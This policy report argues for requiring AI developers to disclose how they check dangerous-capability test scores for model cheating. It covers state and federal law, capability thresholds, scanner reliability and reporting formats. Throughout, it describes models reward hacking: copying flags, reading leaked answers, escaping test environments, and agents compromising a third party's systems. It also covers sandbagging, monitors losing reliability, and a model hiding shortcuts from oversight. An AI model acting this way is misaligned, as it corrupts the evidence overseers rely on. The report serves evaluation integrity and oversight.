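| New York's RAISE Act | A public summary of the results, and a framework "in detail" | Unlikely, unless the framework promises a check |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A machine-readable public summary and, from 2028, an annual outside audit | Possibly, if the auditor takes the wider view of its task and samples transcripts |

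### Federal bills, pre-emption and New York's power to add rules

The states have passed laws partly because Congress has not. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass something similar, according to the Daily Herald. DLA Piper (2026) sees the state laws as becoming a national standard in practice.

Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on September 24, 2026. The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation could match California's maximum penalty after four days and then exceed it. The bill's effect on integrity disclosures would depend mainly on whether the board could set rules on how developers test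 models and report the results.

A federal law could also weaken the state rules by pre-empting (overriding) them. Under its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A federal law that pre-empted state rules on transparency reporting could therefore remove the public summaries, even if it put nothing better in their place.

Developers might also be able to choose to follow federal rules in place of some state duties. In California and New York, officials can designate a federal scheme that developers may follow instead of the state's incident reporting rules, but the transparency report stays compulsory. The Illinois provision is broader, because a developer that follows a designated federal scheme counts as complying with the whole Act to the extent that it meets the federal standards. The scheme must include incident reporting and independent audits,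 and address catastrophic risk in "substantially equivalent" ways, but the Act doesn't explicitly require it to make developers publish test results. A developer might therefore argue that it no longer owed Illinois a public summary.

New York may be able to require integrity disclosures without a new law. In the RAISE Act, the New York State Legislature authorized an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to make rules. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The law's examples concern incidents, plans and frameworks, but the list is open-ended, and a rule on how developers check their scores would fit the stated purpose. A developer could object that the office may only consider such requirements, not impose them. If the rule withstood that objection, it would affect developers well beyond the state.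 Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, in effect every major frontier developer in the world.

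## What unchecked scores do to capability thresholds

Laws in Europe and the United States mostly let AI companies set their own capability thresholds, so the damage an unchecked score can do depends on how each company uses it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most developers have policies under which they compare test results with a threshold to determine whether a model has crossed it. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, people make the final judgement, and the weight they give to scores varies a lot.

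### How much of the decision rests on scores

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests with indicative thresholds set in advance. It can follow them with "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory trials. Staff report the automated results, and anything that should affect their interpretation, to the Safety Advisory Group. The group then decides that the model has crossed the capability threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs a deep dive.

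If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may recommend nothing further. A high score can lead to a deep dive, in which experts may discover that cheating inflated it. Experts are therefore more likely to review an error that makes a model look dangerous than one that makes it look safe.

For GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity, the most convincing evidence came from experts. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that in August, after a few days of early internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a browser without giving it ideas or direction. According to OpenAI, Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections.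 At their request, Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Expert trials can therefore produce misleading successes too, and this one was discovered because people examined it.

The rest of the evidence was mixed. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges Irregular gave it, which involved real software and hardware, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so someone had to decide how much Irregular's result counted against the browser attack.

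OpenAI relied almost entirely on automated scores to conclude that the same model fell short of Critical in biology. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four tests in the current set.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. A model reaches the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company would also consider the threshold met if AI progress had doubled in speed, or seemed likely to, and automation was a plausible cause. No benchmark measures either condition directly. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out an earlier research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

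In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the current threshold. It found Opus 5's research abilities comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5, and said Opus 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's staff. An inflated benchmark score would have a limited effect on a judgement about replacing staff, but it could easily distort a comparison with an earlier model.

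Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses an "alert threshold" to warn that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. The warning can draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. When a model reaches the alert threshold, people assess how close it is to the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, reports that the model reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level.

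The Future of Life Institute recorded the same outcome for an earlier Google model, which was tested on only eight challenges for its ability to help with cyberattacks. If each challenge counted equally, one illegitimate success would have added 12.5 percentage points to its score. A single copied answer could plausibly set off an alarm like this, although Google's experts would then have a chance to notice it.

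### False alarms

Suppose a developer applies extra safeguards once a model succeeds in half of its runs on a hacking test. A new model succeeds in 110 of 200 runs, and the developer applies the safeguards. An integrity check then confirms that 20 of the successes were illegitimate.

| Treatment of the 20 runs | Score | Does the model reach 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 110 of 200, or 55% | Yes |
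| Drop | 90 of 180, or 50% | Just |
| Count as failures | 90 of 200, or 45% | No |

If 45% is the right figure, the developer has restricted the model needlessly. But the model would reach the threshold if it could succeed in 10 of those 20 runs without cheating. Repeating all 20 with the loophole closed is a small burden compared with the harm of a wrong decision in either direction.

Needless restrictions can hinder defenders and delay a company's work. Defenders use proof-of-concept exploits to find out whether a flaw is serious. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reports that the model completed 2.4% of requests to write these exploits with the standard safeguards, and 92% with the special access OpenAI gives to approved defenders. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. The evidence that Astra was dangerous was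 strong, so this was probably not a false alarm, but a false alarm would have hindered defenders and delayed the company about as much.

Many people would accept false alarms, because missing a real danger could be far worse. But false alarms can also weaken the next warning. If a model sets off an alert and Google decides it is still far from the critical level, Google may change the alert threshold. If cheating caused the alert and Google raises the threshold because the model turned out to be unimpressive, a later model with real ability would have to score higher before anyone looked at it closely.

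Estimates of how often cheating inflates scores differ widely. CAISI found illegitimate successes in 0.3% of its Cybench transcripts. *Benchmaxxing*, a post by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that another company, Dreadnode, found cheating in more than a third of the successes on the same benchmark, across nearly every model it assessed. Some of those models read or inferred answers from data about the test's software container.

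CAISI's figure is a share of all transcripts and Dreadnode's is a share of successes only, but this can't explain such a large gap. Different models, internet settings and definitions of cheating probably account for much of it. A success that involved cheating can also still be legitimate, because the model may have solved the task anyway. Still, if a third of the successes behind a score of 55% were illegitimate, the real score would be about 37%.

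### How an inflated old score hides a real rise

When developers compare two models, an error in either score affects the result:

published rise = real rise + (inflation of the newer score − inflation of the older score)

Suppose an older model scored 45%, with 10 of those points coming from copied answers. Its successor, tested offline, scored 47% without cheating. The published scores show a rise of 2 points, but the real rise is 12, because the older model would have scored 35% without the copied answers.

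A developer could then skip a full assessment it should carry out. Before releasing a later version of a model, Google repeats its assessment of critical capabilities only if the new version has meaningful new abilities or a material increase in performance, and only if that increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It looks for the increase partly in general benchmark scores. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar exemption for models no more capable than their predecessors.

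The formula also shows that checking only one model can be worse than checking neither. If copied answers add 10 points to both scores, the published rise is correct, but an evaluator who corrects only the newer score will understate the rise by 10 points. This is an easy mistake to make now, because evaluators are starting to check new models while unchecked scores for old ones remain on their charts.

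An error of 10 points would not erase a very large rise in scores. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold. Removing 10 points from the newer score would still leave a rise of 39 points.

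Small differences are much less reliable. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks a model to predict how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will package themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529 and Astra scored 0.528, which looks like no progress. Models can search the web during this test, and OpenAI doesn't mention checking whether either model looked up the results. If Sol had found some of them and Astra hadn't, the nearly equal scores would hide an improvement.

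Developers already disclose other changes that affect comparisons. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it has changed how it runs and scores ExploitBench since the Sol card, which slightly raised scores overall. It could add a similar note whenever it checks one model's transcripts more thoroughly than another's.

### Does breaking the rules count as a capability?

Some people object to removing any rule-breaking runs. A dangerous capability test is supposed to show what an attacker could do with the model, and an attacker doesn't have to follow the test's rules. If the model reached the goal by a forbidden route, they argue, counting the run as a failure understates the danger.

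The best example is OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which agents that were supposed to be working on the ExploitGym benchmark compromised a third party's systems. ExploitGym gives credit only for exploiting the intended flaw, so an agent could break into a real company and still score zero, and someone who read only the score would conclude that it had failed.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that a low success rate is more dangerous than it sounds, because an attacker can often try many times and needs to succeed only once. At a 1% success rate, with independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. CrowdStrike takes nearly the opposite view, calling it "grade inflation" to report that a model solved a task at least once in ten attempts with an unlimited budget. Irregular's argument is stronger when attempts are easy to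 repeat and nobody notices the failures, as when an attacker searches a copy of some software for flaws. It is weaker for attacks on a live network, where the first failed attempt may alert the defenders.

Irregular's argument also makes integrity checks more important. If a model's only success in 100 attempts came from copying the flag, those attempts provide no evidence that it would succeed if an attacker kept trying.

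The main reply is that capturing a flag in a test harms nobody and matters only as a prediction of what the model could do elsewhere. Kirgis and colleagues split that prediction into two steps, first inferring the model's ability from its score and then inferring its real-world performance from that ability. The first step fails if the model copied a walkthrough, because the score is then not good evidence of its ability.

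The two sides disagree less when they consider specific ways of cheating. How much each one matters depends on whether it would also be available to someone using the model outside the test.

| Forbidden route | Would it help outside the test? |
|---|---|
| Copying a flag from an online write-up | Rarely, because a new target has no write-up |
| Crashing a server instead of exploiting the flaw | Sometimes, if the attacker only wants to cause disruption |
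| Breaking out of the test environment | Often, because the model has defeated a real security barrier |
| Looking up a published laboratory method | Perhaps, if the user couldn't have found or understood it alone |
| Faking the speed measurement in an AI research task | No, because the software is no faster |

The argument for counting rule-breaking is therefore strongest in cybersecurity and weakest in AI research. Biology is harder to judge. Under OpenAI's High threshold, a model's help counts only if it goes meaningfully beyond what a novice could get from the tools available in 2021, including search engines. A model that merely repeats a web page adds little by that standard, but one that finds the right page among thousands and explains it may add a lot.

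Even a successful escape from a test environment needs interpretation, because the model may have used an opening that someone left by mistake. Escaping a carelessly configured environment takes less skill than breaking into a well-defended bank.

The best solution is to exclude the run from the score but keep it as evidence. An escape doesn't show whether the model could exploit the intended flaw, so counting it as a success would make the percentage harder to interpret. But the people deciding on safeguards need to know about the escape, and OpenAI's report to its Safety Advisory Group can already include such observations. Recording the run as a failure without mentioning the escape may leave out the most alarming result of the test.

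### When a check cannot change the decision

Removing illegitimate successes can only lower a score. If the score is below the threshold even with every suspect run counted as a success, finding more cheating won't bring the model up to the threshold. The score can rise, however, if the evaluator also drops failed runs in which the model tried to cheat. A model with 40 successes in 100 runs scores 40%, but dropping 20 failed runs would raise that to 50%.

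OpenAI's four tests for the Critical level in biology are a good illustration.

| What the model predicts | Astra's best score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus package themselves | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

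Successful cheating would have improved these scores, and Astra still missed every threshold. Undetected cheating therefore would not change OpenAI's conclusion, even if nobody read the transcripts.

The argument works only if OpenAI tested the model at its full capability, so refusals, sandbagging or a weak test set-up can still undermine it by making scores too low. OpenAI addresses refusals in its Critical biology tests by reporting results from a version trained not to refuse. But it regards any single measurement as a lower bound, since people may later find better ways to use the model.

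A scoring error could change whether Astra's measured score exceeds the threshold on the virus-packaging test, the first in the table. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in one of METR's task suites that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An underestimate of that size would mean Astra's real score is above 0.61, which is over the threshold. Astra's score on the coronavirus test is much further from the threshold. The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI calls all four preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

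Evaluators can treat refusals just as cautiously by counting every one as a success. On OpenAI's test of practical know-how, where GPT-5.4's result also depended on refusals, this raised Astra's score from 63.3% to 90%, above the 80% threshold. Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions, and its real score is below the threshold if it would have got more than six of those wrong. On another test, of common laboratory procedures, the same adjustment raised its score only from 41.4% to 45.4%, so no assumption about the refused questions could bring it up to the 54% threshold.

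A check may also not change the decision when a score is far above the threshold. Astra scored 55.8% on a virology test with a threshold of 31%. Its score would fall below the threshold only if more than 44% of its successes were illegitimate, which is unlikely for written questions.

In other cases the decision doesn't depend on the score. Even if OpenAI had discarded every ExploitBench result, Astra's attack on the official release of a browser would still have been strong evidence for a Critical rating. METR didn't rely on any of its three time horizons when it judged that Sol fell short of Critical for self-improvement. If a developer already applies High safeguards to a model, checking a test for the High level matters only if someone proposes to remove those safeguards.

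These exceptions hold only for the current decision. A score too low to matter this year may become the baseline for next year's model, and an inflated baseline could hide a real rise in capability. Evaluators should therefore keep the transcripts even when they have no immediate reason to read them.

### Which results most need a disclosure

Scores just above a threshold are an obvious priority. The share of successes that would have to be illegitimate to bring the score down to the threshold is:

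(score − threshold) ÷ score

If a model scores 55% against a threshold of 50%, discounting more than about 9% of its successes as cheating would put it below the threshold. If an evaluator can't rule out that much cheating, readers can't tell whether the model reached the threshold. They need to know what the check found and how much cheating it could have missed.

A risk label tends to hide how close the result was to the threshold. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines OpenAI's rating of GPT-4o as a "Medium" risk for persuasion, under an earlier version of its framework. OpenAI explained that the model's text had only "marginally" crossed the threshold and that its voice had not crossed it. Samadi warns that people may repeat the category more readily than the qualification. A developer that publishes only a label should at least say when the underlying score was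 close enough for a few illegitimate successes to change the label.

Comparisons between models also need a disclosure of how both models' results were checked for cheating. NIST cites comparable results as one reason to detect and prevent cheating. The most important comparisons are those a developer uses to skip a new assessment or to argue that a model adds little risk beyond its predecessor.

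Results that rule out danger need different disclosures. Undetected cheating can't make a model look too weak, so when a raw score is well below the threshold, the developer mainly needs to explain refusals, broken tasks and the test set-up. That explanation isn't enough if the score fell below the threshold only because the evaluator removed some successes. In the earlier example, a developer that counts 20 successes as failures lowers its model's score from 55% to 45% and avoids having to add safeguards. The decision may be right, but the developer benefits from it, and readers who see only the 45% can't tell that it made one.

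## What a disclosure requirement could contain, and the objections

A disclosure rule for dangerous capability results could require anything from a yes or no on whether the results were checked for cheating to an independent review. The table compares five options, from least to most demanding. The costs are rough estimates for a test like the earlier worked example, with 200 runs and 80 scored successes, and assume a person needs half an hour to read a transcript.

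| Option | What a reader could verify | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no statement on whether anyone checked the transcripts | Nothing directly, though a false "yes" would be a clear misstatement | Minutes |
| A description of the method | Whether the check could have caught the likely kinds of cheating | An hour or two of writing, if the evaluator has already done the check |
| Counts, recall, and the score under each treatment of suspect runs | The arithmetic, and whether the conclusion survives a different treatment | About 50 hours of reading, plus building and testing a scanner |
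| Transcripts open to approved outsiders | The check itself, which the outsiders can repeat | Redaction, secure access and staff to help the visitors |
| A signed statement by an independent reviewer | Who did the review, what they examined and who paid them | Days or weeks of a specialist's time |

Even the yes-or-no statement would improve on most of the GPT-5.6 system card, where readers can't tell whether OpenAI checked a score for cheating. But "yes" could mean that someone read 20 of 200 transcripts or all of them.

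Poolside, a company that develops coding models, has published something close to the second option. According to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), all four of its agent benchmarks were vulnerable to cheating, because models could find solutions on the web or in the code's saved history. Poolside removed the history, ran a judge model over every evaluation run, added a manual review and "did not find significant reward hacking". These benchmarks don't measure dangerous capabilities, but a similar passage of a few lines would suit a score for hacking ability. Readers still don't know what counts as "significant", how many runs people read or how much cheating the judge misses. Poolside also built the judge to detect cheating through the web or the saved history, so it may not notice other kinds.

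### A specimen disclosure

For an invented hacking test, a disclosure of the third kind could read as follows:

> We ran the model five times on each of 40 hacking tasks, with internet access only for software downloads. The scoring program counted 80 successes in 200 runs (40%). A scanner searched every transcript for copied flags, leaked answers and unintended exploits. Two people read the 20 successes it flagged and a random 30 of the other 60. They confirmed 12 illegitimate successes among the flagged runs and one among the 30 others. The success rate is 33.5% if these 13 runs count as failures and 35.8% if they are excluded. The scanner caught 41 of 50 test cases, half of them written to look legitimate. The model refused the task in nine of the failed runs.

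If the developer's threshold were 35%, one corrected score would be above it and the other below, and the developer would have to explain which one it had used. Readers can also estimate how much cheating remains. Finding one case of cheating in half of the unflagged successes suggests that there are about two in all of them, but the sample is consistent with as many as eight, which would make the real score 30%.

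### Outside access and independent review

Approved outsiders can repeat a check and may find kinds of cheating that the evaluator never considered. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests adopting the "clean rooms" that companies use during mergers, where a separate team examines confidential files under controlled conditions. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes other safeguards, such as accounts that expire automatically and records of which files each visitor opened. It warns that AI companies may not have enough experienced staff to set these up, and suggests appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. The outsiders should choose which transcripts to read, since a developer could pick the ones that show the least cheating.

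An independent reviewer's signature is stronger evidence if the reviewer had broad access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and take most of the company's statements at face value. At the second, they get samples of the company's testing logs and rerun some of its evaluations, so they can detect cherry-picked results. Auditors at these two levels would not reliably detect deliberate deception. The two higher levels are meant to make that possible, but Brundage and colleagues did not consider them feasible yet in January 2026.

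Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the second. A review of one hacking result should cost far less, because these audits also cover areas such as information security and how the company makes decisions. They want auditors to draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. A transcript reviewer could express the same conclusion by declining to sign.

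### What people found on public leaderboards

Terminal-Bench tests how well agents work through a computer's command line, and anyone can submit an agent to its public leaderboard. The benchmark's *leaderboard integrity update* describes several illegitimate results that the Terminal-Bench community identified. An agent called ForgeCode began each task by writing itself a file of notes, and in several runs it downloaded the solution and put it in the file. The maintainers changed those scores to zero. A company called OpenBlock hid encrypted solutions inside its agent's software and later apologised. Another company, QuantFlow, uploaded the test files with its agent and said it had done so by accident.

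Terminal-Bench now requires transcripts for every successful run. A judge agent reads them all, any run with reward hacking scores zero, and submitters can challenge the verdict. Kirgis and colleagues started their research by reading hundreds of public transcripts from agent benchmarks and leaderboards. Their examples of inflated scores include web-browsing agents that went to the benchmark's dataset online, and agents that were supposed to reproduce a figure by running code but read the answer from a text file.

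Some of the Terminal-Bench cases involved cheating by people, which is less likely in dangerous capability tests because a company has little reason to exaggerate how dangerous its model is. Shortcuts taken by the models themselves are equally possible in both kinds of test. A solution hidden in the agent's software might show up in a transcript only as a suspiciously quick success. Companies should therefore disclose who built the agent software and whether it contained help with particular tasks.

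### Would better tests make checks unnecessary?

If a test had no loopholes, nobody would need to search for cheating. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory, but argue that even the most careful evaluators can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer.

According to Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in the second version of Terminal-Bench, for example. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, still found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed the ranking of the 19 agents. Someone who only wants to know which agent is best could therefore ignore the defects, but 12 points could easily decide whether a model reaches a capability threshold.

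Closing a loophole can also make a test less realistic. NIST says that full internet access is sometimes the most realistic condition for measuring the most a model could do. An evaluator who leaves it on needs the transcripts to find out which answers the model copied. Better tests would reduce cheating, but reading transcripts is one of the main ways to find out what needs fixing in a test.

### Can evaluators trust their scanners?

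A scanner is usually a language model, so it may have the same weaknesses as the model it checks. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested several scanners on a simulated office job. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work. In 60 runs, an agent built on a small Llama model tried one of these tricks 14 times.

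| Scanner | Cheating runs caught, out of 14 | Honest failures wrongly flagged, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| The same small Llama model, told to judge manipulation by its effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
| The same small Llama model, told to count only the two known tricks | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, told to judge manipulation by its effect on the score | 9 | 1 |
| A simple program with two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

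Kezendirane then scripted a trick that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. The agent added extra orders to its list and completed them, which raised the completed share without progress on the required ones. Gemini usually described this accurately but didn't flag any of the first five runs or any of 25 new ones, even when its prompt defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress. The small Llama model flagged all 25, but its explanations described things that hadn't happened.

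The experiment was small and used fairly weak models. The false alarms also matter less for pass-or-fail hacking tests, where an honest failure scores zero and nobody has to distinguish it from cheating. The missed trick is more worrying, because it means a scanner's recall on familiar kinds of cheating may be a poor guide to its recall on new ones.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison on 5,021 labelled examples from six public collections. The two best scanners classified about 93% of the examples correctly. Two of the collections contained transcripts of models using tools over many steps, as they do in hacking tests. The four strongest scanners had 25 to 28 percentage points lower recall on those two collections than on the others. The collections also differ in other ways, so tool use may not fully explain the gap. The comparison left out transcripts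 longer than 32,000 tokens, and many agent transcripts are much longer.

An evaluator should therefore measure recall on transcripts like those from the test in question, and say which kinds of cheating those transcripts included. Combining methods also helps. Together, Gemini and the two fixed rules caught all 14 of Kezendirane's known cases with one false alarm. None of this justifies skipping the check, because an evaluator who doesn't look for cheating won't find any.

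### Time and money

Evaluators often have little time before a release. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that releases several models a year may also object to paying for a check on each one when it could spend the money on more tests.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading transcripts costs less than producing more of them. A scanner reads a full transcript only a few times, whereas an agent processes its growing history at every step. They also think that reading a few transcripts closely reveals more than additional runs would. Scanning can start as soon as the first runs finish.

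Human review takes longer, so a rule could require developers to disclose the method and the uncorrected score on the day of release, and give them another 30 days to disclose the counts and recall. That extension shouldn't apply to a score close to a capability threshold, because the developer would be deciding on safeguards before anyone had finished checking the evidence.

### What can stay confidential

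A transcript may contain working attack code, private test questions or trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, sets out its early thinking on this problem in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. It divides information from biological tests into three tiers: public, shared among trusted experts and governments, and private.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute would publish as much as possible and withhold specific items, including test questions that could end up in future models' training data. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum would share information more widely only when it is highly confident that this is safe. The Canadian institute also distinguishes among the public, developers who need to fix problems, and trusted bodies such as governments.

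Neither document was written with integrity checks in mind, so the table shows where the parts of a disclosure would probably belong.

| Part of the disclosure | Frontier Model Forum | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Method, counts, recall and corrected scores | Public | Public |
| Detailed account of how a model got around a test | Trusted networks | Trusted bodies and the developer |
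| Transcript with a working attack | Private, at least until someone fixes the flaw | Trusted bodies and the developer |
| Private test questions and solutions | Private | Mostly withheld, with a public description |

The first row contains the information readers need most. The Canadian AI Safety Institute even asks evaluators to disclose how people checked any automated scoring and how thoroughly they did so. Confidentiality is therefore a poor reason to withhold the counts, although it is a good reason to restrict access to transcripts.

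The Frontier Model Forum allows exceptions when results are sensitive, and a developer could use one to leave the whole check out of its report. A rule should at least require the developer to say that it has withheld something. The Forum also mentions that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer makes such a claim when it discards successes as cheating and then reports a score below its threshold.

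### Could disclosure help models or developers evade checks?

Someone who knows exactly how a check works may be able to get around it. Kezendirane cites research by Kale and colleagues in which monitors became less reliable when agents had information about the monitoring. Terminal-Bench accepts some of this risk by promising to publish its judge, so that submitters can test their agents before uploading them. This can help an honest team find a leak, but it also lets a dishonest team keep adjusting its agent until it passes.

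Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can publish the kinds of cheating they looked for and the scanner's recall, while keeping its exact instructions and test cases private. The specimen disclosure would reveal to a model that someone checks for copied flags, but that is easy to guess without it.

The greater danger is that a developer will train a model against its own scanner, deliberately or by accident. Keeping the scanner secret from the public doesn't prevent this. Something similar happened when Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, and the model left more of its shortcuts unmentioned. A rule could require developers to state whether they had used the scanner or its verdicts in training, since such training would make any earlier recall figure unreliable.

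### Boilerplate, and the evidence from medicine

If a law requires a sentence about transcript checks, every developer may publish the same vague one. Medical journals have dealt with a similar problem since 1996, when researchers published CONSORT, a checklist of what to report about a randomised trial. One item is how the trial's researchers assigned patients to treatments.

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than others on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, although only five of these differences were statistically significant. Reporting was still incomplete, and some of the improvement may have come from other differences between the journals.

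Requiring authors to submit a completed checklist doesn't ensure that it is accurate. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) examined 12 trials in journals that require a checklist. Six used the wrong version, and only one of the other six papers fully matched what its authors had claimed. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* tested a request for a similar checklist on 1,689 manuscripts about animal research. No manuscript complied fully, with or without the request, and only one item improved. However, *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* cites research in which a compulsory checklist at ten Nature journals improved reporting compared with other journals.

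Having an expert compare the paper with the checklist seems to help more. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, randomly assigned 24 manuscripts to this check or to ordinary peer review. The expert sent authors specific requests for missing information. The checked papers adequately reported an average of 7.0 out of eight important items, compared with 5.7 for the others, and each check took about 87 minutes. Reminding reviewers what to look for seems to help much less. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tested this in two randomised trials with 421 published papers and found no clear benefit.

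Legal duties can have a large effect when compliance is easy to see. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs from before and after a 2007 US law on reporting results in a public registry. The registry had results for 10 of 101 trials before the law and all 41 after it. Before the law, 17 of the 29 trials without positive results were unpublished or published with a misleading interpretation, compared with one of six afterwards. Other changes in those years may have contributed, and six trials is a small sample.

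This evidence favours a form with separate boxes for the number of transcripts read, the number of successes removed, the recall and the scores, because anyone can spot an empty box. Someone with expertise should then compare the form with the evaluator's records. At 87 minutes per document, even a small office could check every major system card. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* added an item on where and how others can access anonymised patient data and the analysis code. The form could likewise state who can apply to read the transcripts.

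### Who could impose the duty

A law can apply to every large developer and penalize those that don't comply. But laws are slow to change, and one that described today's scanners in detail would soon be out of date. A better law would require the basic numbers and let a regulator design the form. New York's new office might be able to do this under its existing powers. The EU's AI Office could ask for the same numbers, though mostly in confidence. A regulator could also employ the expert who checks the forms.

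Brundage and colleagues worry that AI audits could become a "checkbox exercise" and propose a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would also like governments to require audits when buying AI systems. The purchase contracts could require an integrity disclosure too.

Outside evaluators could refuse to test a model unless their contract lets them publish what their check for cheating found. This could happen quickly, but it wouldn't cover the tests that developers run themselves, which make up most of a system card. A developer might also choose a less demanding evaluator, though that would be harder if all the members of a group such as the AI Evaluator Forum insisted on the same clause.

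Benchmark owners can make rules too. Terminal-Bench can demand transcripts because companies want a place on its leaderboard. The owner of a hacking benchmark has less influence over a company that runs the test privately and publishes the score in its own system card, unless the benchmark's licence requires disclosure.

Developers could start disclosing their checks now, without a requirement, and Poolside's report shows that some are willing to disclose at least their methods. But when disclosure is voluntary, a developer that reports 13 illegitimate successes may look worse than a competitor that never checked. Developers would have less to fear from disclosing such numbers if their competitors had to do the same.
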